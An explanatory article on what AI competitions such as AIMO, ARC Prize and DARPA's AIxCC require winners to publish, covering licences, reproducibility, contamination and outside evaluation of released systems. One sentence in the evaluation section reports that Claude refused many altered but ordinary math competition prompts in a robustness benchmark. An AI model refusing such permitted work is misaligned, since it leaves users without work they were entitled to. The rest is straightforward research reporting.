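# Open-Sourcing Requirements in AI Competitions: Scrutiny, Reproducibility and the Risks of Releasing Capable Models

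## What competitions require entrants to publish

In an AI competition, an organiser sets a task, teams write software to perform it without human help, and the organiser pays the teams whose software scores best. The task may be solving mathematics problems or visual puzzles, or finding security flaws in a large program. Many organisers pay a winning team only if it publishes some or all of its system. A release requirement is a rule that makes a prize, a ranking or entry depend on publication.

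Some of the largest contests have an open-sourcing requirement. AIMO Prize's *About the Prize* describes a $10 million fund, launched in November 2023, for AI that can reason mathematically. Half is reserved for the first system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. ARC Prize offers $2 million in 2026 for progress on abstract puzzles and on small game-like worlds whose rules the player has to work out. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. The challenge offered $29.5 million for systems that find and repair software security flaws, according to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024).

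The organisers want the results to be publicly available. ARC Prize says its mission is to speed progress toward open artificial general intelligence, with the winning solutions free for any researcher to use. AIMO hopes for a publicly shared model that can win Olympiad gold, and DARPA (2024) justified its condition as a way to get the technology quickly to the people who write and defend software. Critics worry about publication because nobody can recall a model from the internet, and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards and use it for purposes its makers never intended. Others, who use contest scores to gauge AI progress, object that the strongest models mostly belong to companies that will not publish them, so a contest that admits only publishable systems measures only the open part of the field.

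### How a contest runs

Older contests gave teams the test questions and collected their answers, but prize contests now tend to collect the program itself. In one contest, DrivenData, a company that runs data-science competitions, gave entrants more than 38,000 recordings of young children doing reading exercises and asked for software to estimate whether each child had answered correctly. It withheld the recordings for the final test. Each team uploaded its program with everything needed to run it, and DrivenData ran it on those recordings in a container, a sealed software environment. Test questions that the organiser keeps secret are called a hidden test set. The secrecy guards against contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test problems or their answers, allowing the model to score well from memory.

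Teams can still see their scores and submit again. Kaggle, the platform that hosts AIMO and ARC Prize, usually addresses this with two leaderboards, as in the rules of its contest for the trading firm Optiver, reproduced in HeroX's *Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction*. The hidden data is split into two parts, and entrants do not know which items are in which part. Scores on one part appear on a public leaderboard during the contest, but only scores on the other part, kept on a private leaderboard, decide who wins.

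Suppose the public part has fifty problems, and a team's system solves any given problem half the time. One run yields 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The Optiver rules allowed five entries a day, or about 450 over three months, and the best of 450 independent runs will score about 35 by luck alone. On fifty new problems, the same system will average about 25. In 2025, ARC Prize took the precaution further by using a "semi-private" set for the running standings and scoring the private set once, after the competition closed.

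ARC Prize also blocks internet access during evaluation to keep its test problems secret, since a program that calls a commercial model would send the problems to the company that runs it. Entries therefore cannot use GPT or Claude, though a separate ARC leaderboard with no prize money allows them. To use a model, a team needs a copy it can upload. Training a strong language model from scratch costs more than almost any prize, so in practice teams start from one that someone else has already released online. Offline evaluation thus pushes contests toward open models even without a release requirement.

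Organisers limit computing power as well, partly so that money does not decide the result. ARC Prize allowed each 2025 entry computing time worth about $50. In AIxCC, DARPA paid for computing and the use of commercial models but capped both. Under its *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), any submission that arrives after a team has exhausted either budget does not count. During the scored round, the systems had online access to commercial language models from an approved list and very little else.

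### The parts of a system

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts gradually until the model's output fits the training data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with a comparatively short piece of code, and can also train it further. Making the model requires much more: the data, the training code, the settings and the order of the steps, which together are called the training recipe. An outsider who has only the weights can use the model but has to guess how it was made.

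Contest entrants usually start with a base model, train it further on material suited to the task, such as worked solutions to Olympiad problems, and build a scaffold around it. The scaffold is the software that feeds the model its tasks, stores its notes, runs its tools and picks among its candidate answers. A good scaffold can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize (2026) introduced two mid-contest prizes, and the first went to "The Duck", a Tufa Labs system in which a small language model plays the contest's games by writing and running programs.

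A team can publish any of these parts and withhold the others. If it releases the scaffold without the specially trained weights, outsiders get a program that calls a model they don't have. With the weights but not the training data, they can run the model but can check only indirectly whether that data included the test problems.

### Open-weight, open-source, fully open

"Open" can refer to several degrees of publication. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its developer may keep everything else secret. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit whose list of approved licences determines what counts as open-source software, has set its own standard for open-source AI, which falls between the two.

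Developers of open-source software must publish the source code in the form a programmer would choose to modify. Nobody modifies a model by editing its parameters by hand, so the Open Source AI Definition sets different requirements for AI. The developer must release the parameters, the complete code used to process the data and to train and run the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the result for any purpose without asking permission.

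The third item is a compromise. Under the FAQ for the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, developers must share training data that they may lawfully pass on, say where to find data that is public or for sale, and describe in detail data that they cannot share, such as patients' records. A model can therefore count as open source even if some of its training data is withheld. Some people object that anything less than all the data defeats reproducibility and transparency. The Initiative answers that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of fields like medicine. The objection is stronger for competitions than for medicine, because a description of the data can show that a developer trained on a certain mathematics website but may not show whether last year's test problems were among the pages.

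Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or came with incompatible legal terms. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different licences. The Open Source Initiative treats these results as part of the drafting process and does not certify models. In everyday speech and in many contest rules, "open source" is used more loosely to describe a model with an open-source licence attached to whatever the developer chose to release.

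### The rules compared

Release requirements differ in what a team must publish, which teams must publish, when, under what licence, and what happens if a team refuses. The table's entry for the first AIMO contest, in 2024, is based on AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize*. For comparison, the table also includes three contests with no general duty to publish: Optiver's, one on the platform AIcrowd, and *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026), in which teams design algorithms for mathematical planning problems. In the AIcrowd contest, a forum exchange between NotAlphaGo, an entrant, and Mohanty, an organiser, clarified whether teams had to release their code.

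| Contest | What teams hand over, and to whom | Which teams | When | Licence | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMO Prize, 2024 | Code, methodology, data and model parameters, to the public | Prize winners | By the time of the award | The prize page names none | No prize |
| ARC Prize, 2026 | Own code and methods, to the public | All who seek a prize | Before the official private score | CC0, MIT-0 or similar; an open-source licence for other people's parts | No official score, no prize |
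| AIxCC, run by DARPA | Semifinal and final systems, including models, to the public | All finalists | Within two weeks of the final | Any that the Open Source Initiative approves | Disqualification; the agency may publish the system itself |
| DrivenData, children's reading | Submission and source code, to the public | Prize winners | On accepting the prize | MIT | No prize, possible disqualification |
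| Optiver, from HeroX | Code, to the sponsor | Prize winners | Before the award | Non-exclusive licence to the sponsor | No prize, possible disqualification |
| AIcrowd, from NotAlphaGo and Mohanty | Reproducible code, to the organisers | Prize claimants | Before payment | No public licence needed | No prize |
| *The FrontierOR Challenge* | Code and solutions, to the organisers | Every team | On submission | Licence to run and analyse the code and publish scores | No entry |

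Other contests do not require entrants to publish their models. IOAI's *AI Model Track*, which ran alongside the 2026 student olympiad in artificial intelligence, invited both proprietary and open models.

AIMO's publication requirements are the most demanding in the table because they cover the data and the method as well as the finished model. A later condition requires more detail about training. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a separate 2026 contest in which researchers study the inner workings of AIMO entries, describes training reports by the winning teams as "newly required as a condition for participation in AIMO". Researchers apply for the reports with a one-page proposal, so they may not be available to everyone. Researchers can also apply for the systems, and the contest's own proposal, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), promises AIMO's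 best performers in "standalone, fully reproducible containers".

DARPA drew the line between public and private parts of a system differently. A finalist that trained its own model had to publish the architecture, weights and configuration. It could withhold the training data from the public but had to give the organisers access to it, along with scripts and instructions for rebuilding the model. A team that disguised how its model worked risked disqualification. Commercial products were exempt from publication. In the semifinal, teams could use only models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) by the security firm and finalist Trail of Bits, so the part they had to publish was the scaffold. Anyone who wants to run such a system as the team ran it has to rent the model from one of those companies, and can do so only while the company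 still offers it.

Most organisers require only the winners to publish, so the public sees the top few systems, and a clever idea in a system that came twentieth can stay private. AIxCC imposed the requirement before the final: the seven best semifinalists received $2 million each, and by accepting the money and a place in the final, they agreed to release both their semifinal and final systems, wherever they finished. Before the semifinal, DARPA also gave small businesses $1 million each without requiring them to publish. But 10% of the score for each company's proposal depended on its plan for open-sourcing the system, including the licence, exempt parts and risks.

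The timing of publication can affect whether a team decides to publish. Until 2025, ARC Prize teams could see their final scores before publishing, so a top-scoring team could weigh the prize against what its unpublished method might earn elsewhere. Teams now publish before they learn their private scores, so losing teams publish too, although they can guess their chances from the running standings. The mid-contest prizes of 2026 bring some solutions out even earlier, while rivals have time to build on them. AIxCC, by contrast, forbade teams to share technical approaches with one another during the contest.

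The licences in the table are broadly similar. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the work, provided they keep the copyright notice. MIT-0 removes that condition, and CC0 gives up the author's rights as far as the law allows. ARC Prize accepts stricter terms for components that the team did not write, such as GPLv3, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish it under the same licence. None of these licences lets the author forbid a particular use. A team that wanted to publish its system but forbid its use in cyberattacks could not do so under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. The Initiative regards safety as a matter for regulation and separate discussion, and its definition allows developers to add safeguards but does not require them.

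Software licences rest on copyright, and the law has not settled whether copyright covers a model's weights. The Open Source Initiative therefore asks for approved "terms" on parameters and reserves the word "licence" for code. DARPA told teams with their own models to choose a licence that would let others use and reproduce them, and suggested OpenMDW, which was written for models. The agency added this guidance on 6 June 2025, twenty days before the scored round opened.

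A team that refuses to publish usually loses the prize and may face other penalties. Under the Optiver rules, a team had one week after the deadline to decline. Kaggle could then disqualify the team unless it handed over enough code and documentation to prove that it had followed the rules. Kaggle could also remove the team from the leaderboard and withhold its points and medals. DrivenData also gives entrants a week to decline and reserves the right to disqualify those who do. Entrants can still refuse under such rules, and a company whose system is worth more than the prize has good reason to. AIxCC came close to removing that option. Finalists had to give DARPA all the source code and other files needed to build and run their systems, and DARPA could publish them if the team failed to.

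### What the rules leave unclear

Publication rules are hardest to apply in a common case, where a team downloads an open-weight model whose developer has never disclosed the training data, trains it further, wins, and publishes everything it did. It is hard to say whether that team has published its system. AIMO in 2024 wanted "the teams' code, methodology, data, and model parameters". Read literally, that covers the data a team gathered itself but not the far larger body of text used to train the base model. ARC Prize requires at least an open-source licence on any third-party "code or methods", but does not say whether model weights count as either. If they do, a developer can release the weights under Apache, a common open-source licence, and keep the training data secret. The model then satisfies the licence rule but fails the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

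DrivenData appears to define open source by licence. When an entrant in another of its contests asked what counted as open source, the reply in the forum thread *Can I use LLMs to solve this challenge?* pointed to the Open Source Initiative's list of approved licences, with MIT and Apache 2.0 as common examples. This rule is workable for organisers, who can check a licence in a minute but could hardly audit a training set. However, a licence doesn't show what data the model was trained on.

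The rules are also unclear about how much of its own work a team must publish. ARC Prize asks for "code and methods" and for reproducible submissions, but its list, unlike AIMO's and DARPA's, does not mention weights. Anyone re-running a system that depends on a specially trained model needs either the weights or the time and money to train the model again. "Methodology" and "methods" are vague terms. Some readers would accept a page of prose, while others would expect every setting and abandoned training run.

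AIMO's publication requirements were vague from the start. Prizes depended on a "public sharing protocol", and within days of the launch, Renshaw, Topaz and Rute (2023) were discussing the missing details in a conversation among users of the proof-checking language Lean. Rute asked what the protocol was. The four-item list of 2024 gave the terms for the first progress prize. For the $5 million grand prize, AIMO Prize's general page still names the protocol without giving its terms.

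AIMO has since tried a much stricter rule on base models in a separate contest. In June, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a competition in which experts grade proofs for six Olympiad-style problems. Teams may build only on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, which are all fully open. This prevents teams from winning with a base model whose training data is secret, but leaves them far fewer models to choose from.

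## Reproducibility: can others rebuild and re-run the winning system?

Organisers often ask for a "reproducible" system, but the word can mean three things. It can mean that the published system gets the same score when someone runs it again, that anyone who follows the published recipe gets an equally good system, or that the method still works on problems not used to build or score the system. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a system that has memorised the test questions will repeat its score but fail on new ones.

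To re-run an entry, an outsider needs its exact weights, scaffold and settings, details of the software and hardware, and the test problems, which organisers usually keep private. To retrain it, they need the base model, the full training recipe and enough computing power. To try it on new problems, they need only a working copy and the problems, but they can't be sure the model has never seen those problems without the training data.

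### NVIDIA's winning entry

A team from the chip maker NVIDIA, competing as NemoSkills, won the second AIMO Progress Prize in 2025 with 34 correct answers out of 50. Each entry could run offline for up to five hours on four L4 GPUs (GPUs are the chips that run most language models), and the program had to answer each problem before receiving the next. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built the system.

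The team started with 620,000 discussions from Art of Problem Solving, an online forum for competition mathematics, and had a language model extract the problems. After they removed unsuitable problems and any that closely resembled questions in popular tests, 540,000 remained. Two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, then wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem. The team kept a solution only if its final answer matched the one given on the forum. Where the forum gave no answer, the team treated the models' most common answer as correct. This left 3.2 million solutions.

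The team also wanted its model to write and run Python code partway through a solution, which neither DeepSeek-R1 nor QwQ-32B did when prompted. So the team had another model write 1.2 million solutions with code and kept about 15,000 in which the code did something useful, such as searching through cases too numerous to check by hand. Training QwQ-32B on those examples gave the team a better source of code solutions, and a further round of training and filtering brought the total to 1.7 million.

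When a model attempts a problem many times but finds the right answer in only a few attempts, a majority vote can pick a wrong answer. To address this, the team trained its models to compare up to 16 candidate solutions and choose the best, a method it named GenSelect. The team could not fit GenSelect into the five-hour limit, so the contest entry used majority voting.

The contest model had 14 billion parameters and began as Qwen2.5-14B-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained it on 2.2 million of DeepSeek-R1's written solutions and then briefly on the 15,000 code examples. Finally, it blended the weights from before the code training (30%) with those from after it (70%). On the team's own set of 256 recent competition problems, the blend scored 69.1%, against 66.8% for the code-trained model alone, and its solutions were about a fifth shorter.

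Shorter solutions helped because the contest had a time limit. The team stored the weights at lower precision and added a small helper model that predicted the next few tokens (words or word fragments) for the main model to check. Together these changes raised the speed from 210 to 554 tokens per second. The scaffold allowed 350 seconds per problem, gave hard problems up to 210 extra seconds saved on easier ones, and could stop early when the first four or five of 16 attempts gave the same answer.

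### What outsiders can do with NVIDIA's release

NVIDIA published the code, the dataset and a family of models under a licence that permits commercial use. However, the main 14-billion-parameter model in the release is a later version of the one that won. The winning version was trained on less data and did not use GenSelect. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the released model solves 58.6% per attempt when it can use code, while the winning version solves 50.5%.

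NVIDIA has mostly closed this gap for re-running the system. Its release page, *OpenMathReasoning*, offers the contest model as a separate download. Outsiders still lack the fifty problems, which AIMO never put online. Even with the problems, they should not expect identical answers. The team had set the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, to zero, but identical copies of a problem still produced different solutions. The team suspected that tiny rounding errors changed a few early tokens and that the solutions diverged from there.

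Retraining the contest model is harder. The commands in NVIDIA's *Model training* build the finished models, so anyone who wants the contest version has to work from the paper's prose description. The sample command, for the smallest model in the family, uses 512 GPUs. NVIDIA's tutorial offers a much smaller version of the recipe, but it skips steps such as checking that the solutions are correct.

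The documentation also corrects the paper, which described a second round of training on only harder problems and longer solutions. After the release, NVIDIA's engineers realised that they had filtered just one of the three parts of the data, and they added instructions for reproducing what they had actually done. Someone working from the paper alone would have trained a somewhat different model without knowing why the results differed.

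Outsiders can download the training data but can only approximately repeat the process that made it. NVIDIA's *Dataset construction* points to another group's collection of raw forum posts, which should be similar to what NVIDIA's internal scripts gathered. The release page lists 306,000 problems with solutions and 193,000 without, about 40,000 fewer in total than the paper reports.

It is also unclear how to judge whether a rebuilt system is as good as the original. Near the end of the contest, the NVIDIA team had a newer model that did better on the team's own tests but never got a high contest score. One possible reason is that its solutions were about 10% longer and so took more time. A retrained model could therefore match the original on every published benchmark and still do worse under contest conditions.

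### The precedent and the successor

Numina, a non-profit that works on AI for mathematics, had set the precedent for such releases in 2024, when its team won the first AIMO Progress Prize with a score of 29 out of 50. The team included two engineers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* describes a simpler method. The team trained DeepSeekMath-Base 7B on several hundred thousand problems with written solutions, then on about 60,000 with solutions that used code. During the contest, the system generated 48 candidate solutions to each problem, running code and correcting errors up to four times for each candidate, and took a majority vote.

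Team Numina released the model, the datasets and the training scripts, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). The datasets contain more than 800,000 problems with solutions. An online collection, AI-MO's *AIMO Progress Prize* (2024), also includes a compressed version of the model, along with the problem sets the team used to choose between candidate models.

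Numina's model takes far less compute to retrain than NVIDIA's, since training took ten hours on a single machine with eight GPUs. But the code solutions in its training data came from GPT-4, a proprietary model. Outsiders can reuse those solutions, but they can regenerate them only if OpenAI still offers the same version. NVIDIA's solutions came from models that anyone can download and keep.

NVIDIA has since released a much larger system, which officially took part in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) published the system's two specially trained models, training data, code and submitted proofs in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. Anyone can regrade the proofs without running the system, which is useful because the full run took about 4,800 GPU-hours. A run under the rules of the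 2025 AIMO contest takes at most 20 GPU-hours, on much weaker chips. Because the full system needed so much compute, even its makers tested most of their design choices on a reduced version.

### What a score out of fifty can settle

Suppose a system has probability *p* of solving a problem drawn at random from the kind a contest uses. Over *n* independent problems, its score has a standard deviation of √(*np*(1−*p*)). From NVIDIA's score of 34 out of 50, we can estimate *p* at about 0.68, which gives a standard error of √(50 × 0.68 × 0.32), or about 3.3 problems. The system's true average on such tests could plausibly be from about 28 to 40.

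A second run on fifty new problems has its own error, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 4.7 problems. If an outsider ran NVIDIA's system on new problems of the same difficulty and it solved 30, that would not be evidence that anything was wrong with the original 34. Distinguishing a system that solves 68% of problems from one that solves 64% would take about 1,100 problems for each system.

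Competing systems face the same problems, which makes them somewhat easier to compare, because only the problems that one system solves and the other misses affect their ranking. But there may be few such problems. If two systems differ on ten problems and one solves six of them, it finishes two points ahead, but ten tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about three times in four.

Chance also affects repeated runs on the same problems. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, submitted one unchanged system 21 times to the third AIMO contest. It averaged 39.3 out of 50, with a standard deviation of 1.7 and a range of 34 to 42. At that average, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.9 for runs on new problems. So roughly a third of the variance comes from re-running the system, and the rest comes from which problems are on the test. Averaging an entry's scores over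 many runs removes only the smaller part.

A single good run can mislead a team. Nitarach tried prompting the model to write code first and scored 41, above the usual average. Two further runs scored 38 and 34.

The winner of a large contest has probably also been lucky. Nakago, who competed in the same contest, argued in *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (2026) that its rules rewarded gambling. A team could manage its time aggressively, which lowered its average score but made very high scores more likely. Nakago estimated that if 200 teams did this, about four would reach 45, while a steadier system with a better average would have almost no chance of winning. A winning entry should therefore usually score lower when rerun, even if the team did nothing wrong. Nakago suggested letting programs see all the problems at the start, which would remove much of the luck from time management.

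### When organisers retrained the entries

The organisers of the LLM Efficiency Challenge, held for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, retrained the leading entries as well as re-running them. Teams had 24 hours and a single GPU to adapt an open model from an approved list to a wide range of language tasks. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues, 2025) reports 225 submissions from 182 teams, in separate tracks for two types of GPU. Every team handed over its weights and the code to run them. The ten best in each track then had to share all their training code, and one of the organisers ran it to confirm the results and look for cheating. The contest's limits made this affordable, since training an entry could cost as little as $7 on one type of GPU and $20 on the other.

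The organisers are less clear about how well the check went. They write in one place that they validated all the training code and in another that they "tried to reproduce all the winning entries". They do not report how closely the retrained models matched the originals.

The organisers spent much of their time repairing entries so that they would run. Each team had supplied a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for assembling the software its system needs, and more than half of these failed. Many named a library without specifying the version, so the computer installed a newer one that no longer worked with the team's code. Others relied on files that existed only on the team's own machine. A finished container avoids the version problem because it stores the libraries themselves.

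The organisers also tested whether the entries worked on unfamiliar tasks. Teams knew one set of tasks from the start, but the organisers kept another set hidden until submissions closed and gave it two-thirds of the weight in the final score. Scores on the two sets were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.18 in one track and −0.08 in the other. Some entries did no better than chance on some of the hidden tasks, and the winners did not have the best scores on the known tasks.

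Saroufim and colleagues suggest that either the teams had overfitted, tuning their models so closely to the known tasks that they did badly on others, or the two sets of tasks tested different skills. The correlation was probably also weakened because only teams with high scores on the open tasks went on to the hidden ones, so the finalists' open-task scores varied little. Technical faults also played a part. *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (2026) describes an entry that placed 7th of 33 on the open tasks and 11th of 17 on the hidden ones, where some of its results came back as "NULL". Overfitting is still the most likely explanation for entries that fell to chance level, and retraining them would not have revealed it, because an accurate reproduction would be overfitted too.

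### Base models with secret training data

NVIDIA and Numina both built on models whose developers have not published their training data. Even if nobody outside the developer can rebuild the base model, others may still be able to reproduce the winning system.

Outsiders can re-run the winning model without Alibaba's secret training data, because the weights are enough. They can only partly retrain it, since they can repeat everything NVIDIA did to Qwen2.5-14B-Base but nothing Alibaba did before that. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which wrote the solutions in NVIDIA's dataset, were also trained on unpublished data. When outsiders test the model on other problems, the danger is contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the problems in training. NVIDIA could remove known test questions from its own dataset but not from Alibaba's, so results on old competition papers may be contaminated.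 The contest score is protected from this because AIMO used original, unpublished problems.

How much the objection matters depends on how much of the performance comes from the base model. NVIDIA's published recipe clearly contributed. A model that DeepSeek had trained from the same Qwen base solved 40.1% of the Harvard-MIT problems per attempt, while NVIDIA's finished model solved 52.1% without using code. Outsiders can therefore study a real improvement from start to finish.

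Nitarach's system is a much harder case for defenders of such releases. It used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with no further training. When Nitarach replaced it with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with the same number of attempts per problem, the average score fell from 39.3 to 31.0. No change to prompts or settings reliably improved on the original version. Nitarach published the code, but the score depended mostly on OpenAI's training of the model, which nobody outside the company can repeat.

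The June contest that AIMO Prize limited to fully open base models is one reply to the objection. Few outsiders could afford to retrain even these models from scratch, but they can search the training data for a contest problem or something close to it, which is much cheaper and a more direct test for contamination. The contest's weakness is that it has only six problems. A system with an even chance of solving each will average three, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Partial credit for incomplete proofs may reduce the noise a little, but the contest will still be poor at ranking similar systems.

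### Open code, closed data

Entrants also complain that some organisers demand open code while keeping their data closed. *Openness is a two-way street*, by the geoscience company Agile Scientific, makes this complaint about a contest run by a section of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Teams had to predict one kind of borehole measurement from others, using data from TGS, a company that sells such predictions. They could not share the data, so even if a team published its code, others could not check its results, and a team that posted the data by accident risked legal trouble. TGS, meanwhile, could compare the free solutions with its own product. Agile Scientific wanted TGS to release the data under an open licence.

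The complaint is strongest for training data, which entrants already have and others need for retraining. Organisers have a better reason to hide test problems, at least until the contest ends and for as long as they plan to reuse them. Once they retire a test, keeping it secret mainly prevents outsiders from checking the scores. The LLM Efficiency Challenge's organisers published their evaluation tasks and scripts along with the entries, so anyone can repeat their analysis of overfitting.

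Agile Scientific had helped to run a more open contest in 2016, in which teams identified rock types from borehole measurements and posted their code where rivals could see and copy it. At the competitors' suggestion, the organiser scored the top entries across 100 runs to reduce the effect of chance. The data remained available to researchers, and the two articles about the contest later received 136 citations in total, mostly from people who had returned to the dataset with new solutions.

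## Independent evaluation: what outsiders can learn from a published system

Outsiders can confirm a winning system's score by re-running it, but to learn why it scored well or whether it would do well elsewhere, they have to run their own tests. Which tests they can run depends on what the team has given them. With query access, they can send the system problems and read its answers. With the weights, they can also record what happens inside the model as it works. If they have the code and training data too, they can build altered versions and compare them with the original.

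### What each kind of access allows

Query access is enough to test a system under altered conditions, because the tester needs only its answers. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, and automatically altered their text in 13 ways. They tested eight leading models, both proprietary and open, on the altered problems. The strongest models mostly coped, except that Claude refused many of the prompts, while the open-weight reasoning models failed in various ways.

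Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a system matter. They remove or replace one part, leave the rest alone and measure the score again. Anyone with a working copy of NVIDIA's AIMO entry could switch off its majority voting and see how many fewer problems it solved. Ablating a training step is harder. To learn whether NVIDIA's 15,000 code examples helped, an outsider would have to train the model again without them, which takes the training code, the data and a lot of computing power.

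The weights let researchers study a model's internal activity. As a language model processes a problem, each layer produces long lists of numbers that the next layer uses. Researchers can record these numbers and train a probe on them. A probe is a simple formula, often a weighted sum, used to predict something about the problem or the answer. If its predictions are accurate, the numbers contain that information, although the model may not use it. To check, researchers can change the numbers while the model is running and see whether it behaves differently.

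### Looking for contamination

Outsiders can look for contamination at each level of access, and more access gives them better evidence. With query access, they can compare a model's scores on old and new problems. A model that does much better on last year's contest than on this year's may have seen last year's answers. But the new problems may also be harder, and scores on two tests of fifty problems each are so noisy that only severe contamination would stand out. A more direct check is to change the numbers in an old problem and see whether the model still gives the original answer.

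With the weights, researchers can measure how well a model predicts the text of a problem. A language model gives each token a probability *p*, based on the tokens before it. The better the model predicts the text, the lower the average of −log *p* over the whole problem. An unusually low average suggests that the problem was in the training data, but ordinary wording is also easy to predict, so a low average proves little by itself. Some companies reveal token probabilities to users, which makes this test possible without the weights.

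Searching the training data, where it is public, is still the most direct test. NVIDIA quotes Noah Smith of Ai2, the non-profit research institute that makes the OLMo models, as saying that public data also lets researchers trace a response back to similar examples. But a search can miss a translated or reworded copy, and finding a copy does not prove that the model learned the answer from it.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

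In June 2025 Sapient, an AI research lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It had 27 million parameters, about 1/500 as many as NVIDIA's contest model. Sapient reported that HRM solved 41% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC puzzles. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Sapient credited the score to HRM's brain-inspired architecture, in which a slow planning module and a fast working module take turns updating a shared internal state.

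ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how the contest's organisers examined the system that August. They first ran it on 100 hidden tasks, where it scored 32%. The nine-point drop is only weak evidence that Sapient had tuned HRM to the public tasks, because the organisers had never matched the two sets for difficulty, and with this many tasks the drop is less than two standard errors. They would have expected a badly overfitted system to score about 10% or less. HRM's score was therefore mostly real, at least on ARC-AGI-1. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it solved 2% of the tasks, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

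The organisers then used Sapient's code to find out where the score came from. They replaced the two-module architecture with a same-sized transformer, the standard design for language models. They kept the rest of the system unchanged and did not tune the transformer for the task. The transformer's score came within about five points of HRM's. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the difference.

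HRM's less advertised refinement loop mattered more. The model drafts an answer, feeds it back into itself and revises it, up to 16 times. One revision raised the score by 13 points over none, and eight passes doubled the score of a single pass. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes beat one trained with a single pass by more than 15 points, even when both had only one pass to answer.

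ARC Prize also tested how much HRM learned from other puzzles. Sapient had trained it on the example pairs from the 400 evaluation tasks and on 560 tasks from elsewhere. The rules allowed this because the model never saw the test answers. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other tasks, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from training on examples from the same tasks used in the test. It also depended on extra training data, which Sapient made by rotating, flipping and recolouring the puzzles. Sapient used 1,000 variations of each task, but 300 worked almost as well.

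The source code also showed that when HRM answers a puzzle, it receives the grid and an identifier for the task, but not the example pairs. It must have learned during training which rule goes with that identifier, so it cannot attempt a task it has not trained on. This is a serious limit for a system advertised as a general reasoner.

If the brain-inspired architecture had produced most of the score, replacing it should have caused a large drop. The architecture did help a little, and HRM did worse when the organisers changed how many steps each module took. The organisers did not train a separate model on each task, which would have removed all learning from other tasks, but they guessed that the score would be close to the 21% an earlier system got that way.

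Outsiders with only query access could have found the lower score on hidden tasks, but not the reasons for the original score. The weights alone would not have been enough for the ablations, which required the training code and data. Sapient had published HRM without a prize to win, although ARC Prize verifies only open-source systems of this kind. The case is therefore evidence that publication is valuable, but not that contests have to require it.

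### Robust and spurious answers

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which NeurIPS lists among its 2026 competitions, tries to organise this kind of examination for mathematical models. When a model solves a problem, entrants have to predict whether it would still succeed if the problem were changed. The organisers call an answer "robust" if the model still succeeds after the changes and "spurious" if it fails. The challenge's website offers researchers the AIMO entries in containers, the training reports and up to 128 H200s, which are powerful data-centre GPUs.

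To make the labels, mathematicians turn the solution to a problem into a short program. In one problem about a triangle, the three side lengths become inputs, and the program calculates the answer for any suitable lengths. The organisers can then generate new versions with known answers. They can also reword a problem, rename its variables, move it to a different setting, or add typing errors or irrelevant facts. Experts make subtler changes that exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. One type of change makes the problem impossible, and the model has to recognise that there is no solution.

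*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), an entrant's report, gives the exact labelling rule, which the team checked against all 82 published examples. A model first has to solve the original problem on every attempt. The organisers then measure how far its accuracy falls under each type of change and take the largest fall. The answer is labelled robust if that fall is at most 10 percentage points and spurious if it is at least 25. Cases in between get no label. One damaging type of change is therefore enough to make an answer spurious.

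The organisers need only query access to apply this rule, since they run the model many times and grade its answers. Their proposal for the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* reports similar tests of two proprietary models. Rewording one problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typing errors in another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. These are selected examples, and if each figure comes from ten attempts, as seems likely from the round numbers, the second drop could easily be chance. With access to the weights, researchers might be able to predict such failures without running every variation, and perhaps find their cause.

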